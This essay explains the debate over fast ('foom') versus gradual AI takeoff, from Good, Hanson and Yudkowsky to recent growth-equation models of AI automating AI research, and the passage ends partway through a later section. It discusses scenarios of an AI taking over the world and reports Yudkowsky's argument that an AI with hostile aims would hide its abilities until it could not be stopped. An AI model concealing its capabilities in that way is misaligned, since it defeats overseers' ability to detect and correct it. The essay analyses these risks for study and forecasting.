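# Fast or gradual AI takeoff: why a sudden jump in capability feels close, and whether the evidence supports it

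## What "foom", fast takeoff and gradual takeoff mean

"Takeoff" is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. "Foom", also called hard takeoff or fast takeoff, is the idea that this period could last only days to months, usually within one project, because the AI improves itself. In a gradual takeoff the same change takes years, and weaker systems transform the world before the strongest ones arrive.

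In *Foom Debate, Again*, the economist Robin Hanson, who thinks foom is unlikely, describes it as a scenario in which a small project has a cheap machine in a basement that nobody outside has noticed. The machine's abilities are low at first, but it can change its own mental architecture, and over something like a weekend it becomes powerful enough to take over the world.

### Where the idea and the word came from

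Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the worry back to Alan Turing, who thought in 1951 that once machines could think, they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". The British mathematician I. J. Good supplied a mechanism, which he named the "intelligence explosion" in his 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good was in favour of building such a machine, and his paper opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine."

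Good's argument leaves the speed open. Each redesign could take an hour or ten years, and each could bring less improvement than the one before. "Recursive self-improvement", in which AI helps develop better AI, which then helps more, is therefore different from an "intelligence explosion", which is recursive self-improvement strong enough that progress keeps accelerating. *Superintelligence 6*, Katja Grace's reading guide to a chapter of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, gives an example of a feedback loop too weak to explode. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster. Its staff spend perhaps 0.5% of their working hours searching the web, so the company saves 0.05% of its working time and makes its next improvement 1.0005 times as fast, which hardly anyone would notice. Bostrom uses "crossover" for the point beyond which a system's further improvement comes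 mostly from its own work.

The word "foom" imitates the sound of something catching fire all at once. People often write it in capitals, but it is not an acronym. It became a standard term after Hanson argued with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008. The posts appear in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). In one of them, "AI Go Foom", Hanson restated the argument he was attacking. According to that argument, a machine can rewrite its source code and redesign its hardware, whereas people mostly change themselves only by thinking new thoughts. A mind that works on improving itself grows faster as it gets smarter, so a single computer might go "in a few days" from less than human intelligence to being able to take over the world.

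Yudkowsky argued instead that, in all of history so far, whatever did the designing stayed nearly fixed while its products accumulated. Natural selection produced brains, and brains produced science, but science has not rewired the brain. An AI that redesigns itself would be the first exception, because its improvements would also improve the designer. Yudkowsky expected either almost no progress, because the system is too weak to improve itself much, or an explosion. He thought only a very particular rate of diminishing returns would produce anything in between. By "fast" he meant weeks or hours rather than years or decades, though he added that his argument would still hold if a foom took two years.

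Yudkowsky observed that most critics disputed the speed of a takeoff, while Hanson mainly disputed that one project could achieve it alone. Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build better tools for building tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed the public its first computer mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. But the team never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools, and it dispersed after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually build up across a large community of makers and users. He later compared minds to cities, arguing that nobody fears someone will discover a theory of cities and build one that suddenly outcompetes all the others, because a city's success depends on getting many interlocking details right.

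Hanson estimated that the world has about ten orders of magnitude more capacity than one human. Since the AI would start far below one human, he calculated that it would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude to take over. He argued that growing that much in a week would be far outside anything growth economists or most AI researchers would estimate. Yudkowsky replied that this was the wrong calculation, because people would first spend some years improving the AI to a critical point, and fast growth would begin only after that.

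This rests on a disagreement about what intelligence consists of, which nobody in 2008 had a way to settle. Yudkowsky held that intelligence is mostly architecture, and that architecture is mostly deep insights, which a clever enough machine could find quickly. Hanson held that slowly gathered knowledge might matter as much. He granted that evolution had probably left large improvements to the mind undiscovered, but saw no reason to think anyone could find many of them quickly.

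Hanson's own forecast has held up less well than these objections. The blogger Scott Alexander notes in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that Hanson expected the first human-level AIs to be scanned and uploaded human brains, but machine learning has advanced much faster than brain uploading. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has since taken over from Hanson in arguing for gradual takeoff, though he still gave fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

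### Four separate questions

A person who says that foom is coming may be making a claim about how soon AI will reach human level, how fast it will improve after that, how smooth progress will be, or how concentrated the gains will be. These are separate questions, so someone can expect human-level AI soon but slow improvement afterward.

"Timelines" refers to how soon human-level AI will arrive, which is a separate question from how fast the takeoff will be. Someone could expect human-level AI only in 2060 and still expect it to far surpass humans within a week of its arrival, while someone else could think that the takeoff has already begun and will last another fifteen years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, treats the speed of capability gain as a separate point of dispute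 from whether current methods can reach human level and how quickly new abilities spread through society.

People most often confuse speed with smoothness. Alexander's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. It becomes significantly superhuman within another year. Progress in this model is fast but has no sudden jumps. Alexander compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski down safely.

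The opposite combination is also possible. A "discontinuity" is a single advance worth many years of progress at the earlier rate, and it need not lead to further advances. Yudkowsky's example is an optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster. When applied to its own code, it gets one boost of perhaps 50% and then never improves itself again. A 50% gain may be too small to count as a discontinuity, but a much larger gain could also happen once and lead to no further improvement.

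Whether a path looks smooth also depends on what an observer can measure. Alexander imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a paper in a minor journal about progress on some test, while the same growth rate later takes it from 66 to 200 in a year and society changes completely.

"Local" describes growth inside one project rather than across the whole economy. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes Hanson's description of local growth, in which a small team with one AI system and resources that are tiny on a world scale finds a big innovation in software architecture. Hanson doubted this, but he didn't expect slow change either. Extrapolating from past accelerations in economic growth, he had the world economy doubling about once a month after the next great innovation, which would multiply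 it about four thousand times in a year. A two-year foom in one secret laboratory would be much slower than that, but it would be local, while Hanson's economic growth would not. Hanson objected that if such an AI became visible after one year, the world would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but not unheard of.

Whether takeoff is local affects who can influence the outcome. If one project pulls far ahead, it has little chance to learn by trial and error, so safety depends on what it prepared beforehand. If many companies and governments advance together over years, they have time to test weaker systems and pass laws, but, as Alexander points out, no single party controls what happens.

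### Two standard definitions

Bostrom classifies takeoffs by how long it takes to get from human-level general machine intelligence to radical superintelligence. Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, gives the three classes: a fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely and did not rule out a slow one.

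AI passes people at different tasks in different years, so "human level" spans a long period and it is hard to say when a takeoff starts. In Alexander's summary of Yudkowsky's view, the whole process takes anywhere from a few hours to a few years, depending on where one starts measuring.

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, avoids that problem by measuring the world economy. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. (Similarly, there should be an eight-year doubling before a two-year one.) The takeoff is fast if the one-year doubling comes before any four-year doubling is complete.

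To see what this means in practice, take a constant growth rate *g*. Output doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years:

| Growth per year | Time for output to double |
|---|---|
| 3% | 23 years |
| 9% | 8 years |
| 19% | 4 years |
| 41% | 2 years |
| 100% | 1 year |

Christiano's "slow" takeoff includes four years in which world output grows by an average of 19% a year, and after that a year in which it grows by 100%. If that year comes immediately after the four, the world economy quadruples in five years. At its current rate of about 3% a year, it would grow by 16% in that time. Bostrom's classification would make this a moderate takeoff, not a slow one, so "gradual" is a better word than "slow", though it still understates the speed.

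A small difference in growth can also change the test's result. Suppose growth in five successive years is 5%, 10%, 20%, 45% and 100%. Output grows by a factor of 2.01 over the first four years, so the takeoff counts as slow. If the 45% were 40%, the factor would be 1.94 and the takeoff would count as fast, though people living through it would notice little difference. The definition is useful for clear cases, such as growth that jumps from 3% to 100%, but much less useful near the boundary.

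### The objection to measuring output

Christiano chose world output because he thinks it moves with other things that matter. He argues that an AI slightly weaker than the most powerful kind would bring nearly the same economic growth and military capabilities. Critics reply that AI could become decisive before it noticeably raises gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of output.

Alexander reports two reasons Yudkowsky gave for this. First, regulation can hold back useful products for years. Yudkowsky has said, seriously, that AI might destroy the world before the average person can buy a self-driving car. Second, an AI with hostile aims would have reason to hide its abilities until it could no longer be stopped. In either case, someone watching the economy would see nothing unusual until very late. European colonial expansion is a partial precedent, since much of it came before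 the sharp rise in world economic growth.

Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers that shows how far use can lag behind ability. The median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Many forecasters now expect human-level AI far sooner than that, and wording alone can shift such answers by ten to fifteen years, but that is too little to explain a 69-year gap.

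A gradual takeoff could also look sudden without hidden abilities or slow regulators. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that AI can grow steadily and remain a tiny part of the economy until just before it dominates. Christiano replied with a simple model in which total output is human output plus AI output. If human output stays at 1 and AI output triples every year, AI output rises from 1/81 to 1 over four years, and total output rises from 1.01 to 2. Ordinary growth in human output would make that a full doubling. In the fifth year, AI output rises from 1 to 3 and the total doubles again, from 2 to 4. Tripling each year is therefore almost exactly on Christiano's boundary between slow and fast takeoff.

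If AI output instead grows tenfold each year, the first one-year doubling comes when AI output rises from 1/8 to 10/8, which takes the total from 1.125 to 2.25. Four years before that doubling began, AI output was 1/80,000, so AI added only about 12% to the economy over those four years. This takeoff is fast by the output test, even though AI output followed a smooth exponential curve.

Christiano expected reality to be slower than the model, partly because people and AI produce more together than the sum of what each produces alone, which raises output earlier. He still raised his probability of a fast takeoff, by his own definition, from 30% to between 40 and 50%. Almost all of that was for scenarios close to the boundary between fast and slow. So the objection seems right that GDP is a reasonable measure of when AI has changed the economy but a poor warning of when AI has become dangerous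 or hard to stop. Evidence about the speed of takeoff also has to come from AI systems and AI research.

### How companies build and test AI models

Most of that evidence concerns "frontier labs", the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known. A model here is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts little by little.

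Labs can improve a model in several ways. They can use more "compute", meaning processing power and the hardware behind it. They can find better algorithms, which reach the same ability with less compute, and gather or generate better data. After pretraining, the main training run in which a language model learns to predict text, they can use "post-training", which rewards the model for good answers and for completing tasks. The difference between compute and the other methods is important for foom because an AI that does research could improve algorithms, data and post-training by writing software, perhaps very quickly, while more compute requires more chips, factories and power stations.

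Researchers measure the result with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring them. A benchmark can distinguish models only while its tasks are neither too easy nor too hard for them. According to Sarma and colleagues, leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning the best models score near the maximum and the benchmark no longer shows further progress. Test questions also leak into training data, which inflates scores.

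Finally, labs have stronger models than the ones they release. They test new models and use them in their own work before the public sees them, and they never release some of them. Labs are therefore best placed to track how much AI research is done by AI, which Sarma and colleagues consider the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains. But they have competitive reasons to keep the figures private. Outsiders mostly see the releases, so abilities that grew over months of training reach them in a single day.

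## Models of AI that speeds up AI research

Whether AI that improves AI would keep accelerating depends on how much research effort each improvement adds and how much harder the next improvement is to find. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expressed the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as "optimization power" divided by "recalcitrance". Optimization power is the amount of skilled design work that people, and the system itself, put into improving it. Recalcitrance is how much of that work a given improvement takes.

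Suppose a system does all its own design work, so that optimization power rises in step with its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially and every doubling takes the same time. If recalcitrance falls, each doubling comes sooner than the last. If recalcitrance rises fast enough, progress slows down. The ratio of optimization power to recalcitrance helps organise the question but can't be used to answer it, because nobody has a unit for recalcitrance.

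### The growth equation

Economists have a similar model whose quantities they can at least try to measure. Charles Jones introduced it in 1995 to describe how research raises productivity in a whole economy. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how recent writers apply it to AI:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

- *A* is the level of technology. For AI it usually means software efficiency, or how much AI work one unit of compute can do. dA/dt is the speed at which *A* rises.
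- *L* is the amount of research labour, and δ (delta) is a constant for how productive that labour is.
- λ (lambda) is at most 1 and allows for researchers who duplicate one another's work. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress about 1.5 times as fast.
- β (beta) is above zero and allows for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.4 and the number of researchers stays the same, the percentage growth rate of *A* falls by about a quarter each time *A* doubles.

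With a fixed number of human researchers, growth therefore slows down. This changes if AI does the research. The amount of AI labour is then the compute available, *C*, multiplied by the work that each unit of compute can do:

L = CA

A lab that doubles its software efficiency can now run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Putting *CA* in place of *L* gives:

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

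Let p = 1+λ−β be the new exponent. If compute stays constant, p determines how *A* grows. When p is 1, growth is exponential. When p is below 1, *A* keeps rising but its growth rate falls. When p is above 1, the growth rate itself keeps rising, and *A* would pass every finite level by a particular date (a vertical asymptote).

Since p is above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β, the same condition is that λ/β is above 1. This ratio is the "returns parameter", r. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Its great advantage is that it can come from data on human researchers. When *A* grows at a steady rate, the equation implies that r equals the growth rate of *A* divided by the growth rate of research labour. (Ord uses the letter r for the exponent, which is p here, so his r and the r of most other writers are different numbers with the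 same threshold.)

The same r can also go with different values of p. If r is 1.5, p is 1.2 when λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, but only 1.1 when λ is 0.3 and β is 0.2. So r shows whether progress accelerates, but how quickly it accelerates also depends on how well researchers can work in parallel.

### What the threshold means in practice

Suppose the first doubling of software efficiency takes 12 months. Each later doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. Ten doublings make software 1,024 times as efficient:

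| p | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten doublings | Date of the asymptote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 42 months | 242 months | none |
| 0.98 | 14 months | 128 months | none |
| 1 | 12 months | 120 months | none |
| 1.02 | 11 months | 113 months | after 73 years |
| 1.2 | 3 months | 70 months | after 93 months |

Yudkowsky has long compared this threshold to the one in the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. In a chain reaction, a neutron splits an atom, which releases more neutrons that can split more atoms. While each fission caused fewer than one further fission on average, every burst of neutrons died away. The team kept adding layers, and when the average reached 1.0006, the number of neutrons doubled about every two minutes until Fermi shut the pile down. Yudkowsky concluded that an AI whose improvements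 each lead to 1.0006 further improvements is hugely different from one where the figure is 0.9994, even though the step between them may look tiny to the people who make it.

This is right about the long run, but the table shows why it can mislead about the next few years. With p at 1.02, software takes almost a decade to become a thousand times as efficient, only 15 months less than with p at 0.98. An average of 1.0006 was enough for fast growth in Fermi's pile because a generation of neutrons lasted about a tenth of a second, so more than a thousand generations fitted into two minutes. A thousand cycles of a month-long research loop would take most of a century. An AI project could therefore cross the threshold without a foom. For a foom, it would have to be well above the threshold, have a very short loop, or start from an already high rate of progress.

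The comparison also exaggerates the slowdown below the threshold. The chain reaction in a pile just below 1 dies out, but AI software with r just below 1 keeps improving, a little more slowly each time.

### Estimates of r

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson tried to work out whether the returns parameter is above or below 1. (Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.) They ask what would happen if AI could do all AI research while the amount of hardware stayed fixed.

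They explain r with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and it takes two papers to double efficiency, after which the same hardware can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress fizzles. If the next doubling takes only three papers, and each later one takes 50% more than the one before, the doublings last 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and efficiency in the example becomes infinite after eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up only if the number of papers needed for a doubling less than doubles each time. The value of r is 0.63 in the first case and 1.7 in the second.

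To estimate r, Eth and Davidson relied mainly on work by the research group Epoch AI. The best data come from image recognition, where the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. If effort is measured by the number of researchers in the field, the median estimate of r for image recognition is 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Central estimates for other kinds of software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logical satisfiability problems.

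These figures leave out post-training and the value of entirely new abilities, so Eth and Davidson raised their best guess to between 1 and 4. They then cut it to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had a growing supply of hardware for their experiments and the AI researchers in this scenario would not. The threshold falls well inside this final range. They also acknowledge that the estimate relies on image-recognition data about the computing power needed to *train* a model, although L = CA depends on the computing power needed to *run* one.

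*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a second calculation, based on language models. It assumes that algorithmic efficiency and total research effort, including compute for experiments, have both tripled each year, which puts the return to research, r, at exactly 1. But the efficiency estimates it lists range from a factor of 1.5 a year for pretraining at small scale to a factor of 10 a year for the whole process of building a model, partly because they cover different things. If research effort tripled each year, the first estimate would make r about 0.4 and the second about 2.1, so disagreement about how fast software has already improved is enough to change the result from a clear fizzle to a clear explosion.

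A fizzle could still be fast. Eth and Davidson consider a case where r is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes one month. Each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, but software still becomes about 30 times as efficient in just under a year.

### How much progress could fit into one year

Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated the size of such an explosion in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They imagine a lab that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI researchers, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, and whose compute then stops growing. They ran a version of the growth equation many times, each time drawing values at random from ranges that they thought plausible. Three of those ranges do most of the work:

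| Quantity | Range | Median | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate speed-up of software progress | 2 to 32 times | 8 times | Small surveys of AI researchers and a simple economic model |
| Returns parameter, r | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 | Image-recognition data with several adjustments |
| Room for software to improve before it reaches its limits | 10^6 to 10^16 times | 10^11 times | Comparison with how efficiently people learn, and guesses about how far AI could exceed that |

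They found a probability of about 60% that the explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about 20% that it would fit in more than ten. The probabilities for the same amounts of progress within four months were about 40% and 10%. A "year of progress" is the amount that compute and software together have recently produced in a year. Since they attribute half of recent progress to software, three years of progress in one year requires six years' worth of software improvement.

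Much of the 60% does not depend on an explosion. If software progress becomes eight times as fast on the first day and then never accelerates, the lab gets eight years of software progress in a year, or four years of AI progress. The acceleration in the median case is quite weak. With r at 1.2 and Davidson and Houlden's median value for how well researchers can work in parallel, each doubling takes only about 3% less time than the one before. They also assume that r declines steadily to zero as software approaches its limits, so r would fall below 1 after a sixth of the doublings needed to reach them. Software progress would therefore speed up greatly at the start, stay fast for a while and then slow. That would be extremely disruptive, but much slower than a takeoff over a weekend.

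The median r of 1.2 comes from a series of adjustments. Davidson and Houlden start with Epoch AI's 1.4. They double it to 2.8, because more efficient training also produces more capable models, and raise it to 4 for post-training. They then reduce it to 3 because compute for experiments would no longer grow, to 1.7 because researchers could no longer pick the easy improvements that each larger generation of hardware opens up, and to 1.2 because some of today's opportunities will be gone by 2030. Each step is reasonable, but several are little more than guesses, and together they move r by more than its distance from the threshold. Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say they do not put much faith in the specific numbers.

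### The time each round takes

In the growth equation, improvement is continuous, so every small gain in efficiency immediately adds to the research that produces the next gain. Real AI systems must write code, wait for experiments to finish and often train a new model before each gain. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the "generation time". He proves that a vertical asymptote is impossible unless the generation time shrinks towards zero.

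If each trip takes at least a month, only a finite number of trips can happen before any given date. Each one adds a finite amount, so *A* is still finite on that date. This is true even if the gains per trip are very large. If every trip adds the square of the current level, growth is much faster than exponential, but there is still no asymptote. An asymptote requires infinitely many trips in a finite time, so the trips must also shorten quickly enough. Halving the length of each trip would be enough, but trips of 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year, 1/4 year and so on would not, because their total length grows without limit.

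Ord's example of a loop that does shorten quickly enough comes from Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, who published it in 1985. Suppose that computing speed doubles every two years, and that AI running on those computers takes over the work of making them faster. After the first doubling the AI works twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on:

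2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

After four years, computing speed would be infinite. But if no doubling can take less than a month, because factories need at least that long to produce a new chip, the doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and then one month each. Computers are then 64 times as fast as at the start after four years, and about 260,000 times as fast after five. If the minimum is six months instead, they are 16 times as fast after four years and 64 times as fast after five. So any minimum removes the asymptote, but the length of the minimum matters far more to the people living through the growth.

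Ord thinks the generation time very likely has some minimum. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines takes decades and improving pretraining takes months, while an AI might rewrite its "scaffold", the software that connects a model to its tools, in seconds. The fastest of these loops affect only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so they would probably run out of improvements early. Ord considers it plausible that growth would accelerate while AI shortens the generation time, settle into a very fast exponential once that time reaches its minimum, and finally level off. He doesn't find this reassuring, since even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring ten years of progress every year.

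Eth and Davidson had already considered the time it takes to train new models. If a training run takes two months and software becomes 30 times as efficient, a lab could use part of the gain to make the run a third as long and the rest to train a model with ten times as much effective compute. When Davidson and Houlden added this trade-off to their simulation, their main probabilities changed by no more than about two percentage points. This is a good answer to the claim that training time would stop an explosion at the start, but it does not answer Ord, because their calculation allows training runs to keep getting shorter for as long as progress accelerates.

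A simulation by Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, illustrates the same limit. In the simulation, intelligence helps an agent choose which hypothesis to test but does not shorten the test. Even an agent that always chose the best hypothesis needed about 900 units of time when each test took 100 units, compared with about 9 when each test took one. Assuming that intelligence cannot shorten tests guarantees some effect, but the size of the gap illustrates why test length matters. AI research, done mostly on computers, has much shorter tests than drug development or chip manufacturing.

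### Whether AI researchers can do without more compute

Another weak point is that L = CA counts only labour, while researchers also need compute to run experiments. If a lab suddenly has a thousand times as many AI researchers but no more chips for experiments, most of them might have to wait to run theirs.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well labour can replace compute, which economists call the "elasticity of substitution", σ (sigma). If σ is above 1, a lab can make up for scarce compute with more labour, and the condition for an explosion is still that λ is larger than β. If σ is below 1, the scarce input limits progress, and an explosion needs β to be negative. This would mean that ideas become easier to find as research advances, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

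They collected data on wages, staff numbers, compute prices and compute use at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, for a total of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Their first method measured how much more compute companies buy per employee when compute becomes cheaper relative to wages. If they buy much more, compute and researchers are probably good substitutes. This method gave a σ of 2.58, which leaves an explosion possible. Their second method gave −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

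The two methods disagree because they count compute differently. The price of a unit of compute fell sharply relative to wages, and companies responded by using far more of it. But the largest models also grew. If researchers need experiments close to the size of the best current model, the cost of each experiment rose faster than wages, and companies kept paying for them. The same purchases then look like evidence that labour cannot replace experiments.

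Neither result is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used one third as much compute for research as for training. An error in this ratio would matter only if the true ratio changed over time, but they warn that such changes could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute on experiments and 10% on final training runs, a ratio of nine to one, not one to three. The second estimate also fits poorly with history. If the number of large experiments never grew and additional staff were useless without them, algorithms could have improved at a steady rate only if ideas were not getting harder to find. In the first estimate, σ dropped to 0.89, just below the threshold, when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices in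 a different way.

Eth and Davidson give several reasons why a fixed supply of compute may not stop an intelligence explosion. As software becomes more efficient, each experiment needs less compute, so the same chips can run more experiments. Researchers can use small experiments to predict the results of large ones, as OpenAI did when it forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. AI systems doing the research could catch bugs before an experiment starts and stop it as soon as the answer is clear. They could also focus on scaffolds and other improvements that need little compute.

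How well these replies hold up depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the best models. If experiments can stay the same size, better software reduces the compute each one needs. If they have to grow, that saving disappears, because labs use the same efficiency gains to train larger models. Whitfill and Wu also show that the ability to learn from small experiments changes the condition for an explosion only if AI keeps getting better at it.

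Davidson and Houlden's result could also depend on this question. They set σ to 1, with labour and compute equally important. They lowered r only from 4 to 3 to account for compute no longer growing, partly because the number of near-frontier experiments had not grown in the past. If compute for useful experiments had grown as fast as the number of researchers, their equation would require halving r to 2. The remaining adjustments would then lower it to about 0.8, and in the median case progress would fizzle from the start.

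Compute, however, would probably not stay fixed. Cunningham and colleagues add a loop in which better AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data. A single company can benefit from this loop long before the whole economy does. The loop makes acceleration more likely, but construction and chip production limit its speed, so it supports a takeoff over years better than one over weeks.

### More researchers or better researchers

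The growth equation also treats twice as many copies of an AI as twice as much research labour, however capable the AI is. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that this implies enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Ord similarly says that a model in which *A* stands for efficiency describes an explosion in the amount of labour, not in intelligence. He sees the model as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself smarter.

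In Tadepalli's model, AI improves in capability, which is the share of research tasks it can do, and in efficiency, which is how much work it gets from each unit of compute on those tasks. Improving only efficiency eventually fails because the tasks that only people can do hold up the rest, and improving only capability fails because the same compute has to cover more tasks. Capability and efficiency therefore have separate returns parameters, and both must be above 1.

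Tadepalli used AI models' time horizons to estimate a capability return of 3.45, well above the threshold. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs for them. The efficiency return was 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. When Tadepalli sampled from the uncertainty in all the inputs, an explosion occurred in 49% of the simulations. None occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, compared with 85% in the fifth with the fastest. These probabilities are probably too high as real-world forecasts if experiments are a serious bottleneck, since the model leaves out experimental and training compute.

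Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the loop is currently too weak to sustain acceleration but is getting stronger. They also describe how an acceleration could begin and then stop. If AI is good at improving one part of the training process but not another, overall progress accelerates until the neglected part accounts for most of the cost of training, and then it stalls. Some parts also have limited room for improvement. If a program already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, for example, research can at most double its speed. An explosion could also be limited to certain kinds of work. AI might become extremely good at optimising algorithms, where a computer can check the result immediately, but improve more slowly at work whose quality is hard to check.

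### Thorstad's case against the growth assumptions

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that people who predict an intelligence explosion have not given enough support for the growth it requires. Rapid growth would have to continue until AI is far beyond human ability, and Thorstad thinks such an unusual claim needs strong evidence. He gives several reasons to expect growth to slow: good ideas become harder to find, a single slow step can hold up the whole process, and physical limits restrict how far hardware can improve. He also argues that intelligence may rise much more slowly than the resources behind it. In chess, for example, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in playing strength.

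Thorstad's best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find is about computer chips. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years or so took about 18 times as much research effort in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. But the growth equation already includes this effect through β, and the chip figures are compatible with a high r. Over those four decades, research effort doubled about four times while the number of transistors doubled about 21 times, which suggests an r of about 5. Eth and Davidson report estimates of 5 to 7 for computing hardware, though they say these may be somewhat too high. Chip research was done by people, whose numbers grew slowly, so progress did not accelerate explosively. The chip evidence shows that ideas do get harder to find, but not that this effect is large enough to prevent such an acceleration when AI supplies the research labour.

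The chess example has a similar weakness. Players' strength is usually measured in Elo, a logarithmic scale. Ord notes that a steady rise in Elo is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Whether returns to intelligence are diminishing can therefore depend on the scale, and nobody has shown which scale is right for research ability.

Thorstad's demand for *sustained* growth is harder to answer. All the estimates of r come from periods when people did nearly all the research and compute was growing quickly. For an explosion, r would have to stay above 1 through many more doublings under very different conditions. Davidson and Houlden assume in their model that it would not, and in their median case the acceleration ends early. Eth and Davidson reply that human intelligence is probably nowhere near a fundamental limit and that the first AI able to automate AI research would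 probably learn much less efficiently than a person, so there should be plenty of room for improvement. This is a good reason to think that software can become much better, but it is weaker evidence about how much work each step would take.

### Measuring the loop directly

More calculations with the same historical data are unlikely to settle much of this. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that labs give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare how much progress each team makes. This would directly test whether labour and compute can replace each other. It would be expensive, though less so if labs used AI labour instead of extra people. An even cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would expect with twice as many researchers, twice as much compute, or both.

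Better data would also help. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in his model, compared with 24% for all the other inputs combined. Ord wants labs to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and post-training. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much labs spend running AI models for their own research, although that is the quantity L = CA describes.

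Ord shows that even good measurements over a finite period can't prove that an explosion will or won't happen unless one assumes a particular form for the growth equation, because returns could improve or worsen later. A measured r of 1.3 would be evidence that progress is accelerating now, but how long the acceleration lasts would depend on how r changes as software improves and on how short the loop can get.

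## Arguments for a jump that needs no feedback loop

AI could suddenly become much more capable even if it never helped to develop its successors. The returns parameter would then be a poor guide to the danger, because ordinary work by human researchers could produce a jump that even they didn't expect. The six main arguments for expecting such a jump share the claim that steady work on AI can produce a very uneven rise in what AI can do.

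Christiano considered and rejected most of these arguments in his 2018 essay. Yudkowsky answered the essay section by section in an online chat with him on 14 September 2021. They disagreed mostly about whether the systems that come shortly before a very powerful AI would already have large effects (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021).

### Why Christiano expects weaker versions first

Christiano's own argument is that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse AI, and that the slightly worse one would bring almost as much economic growth and military power. If both premises are true, the world will already be changing rapidly when the incredibly intelligent AI arrives.

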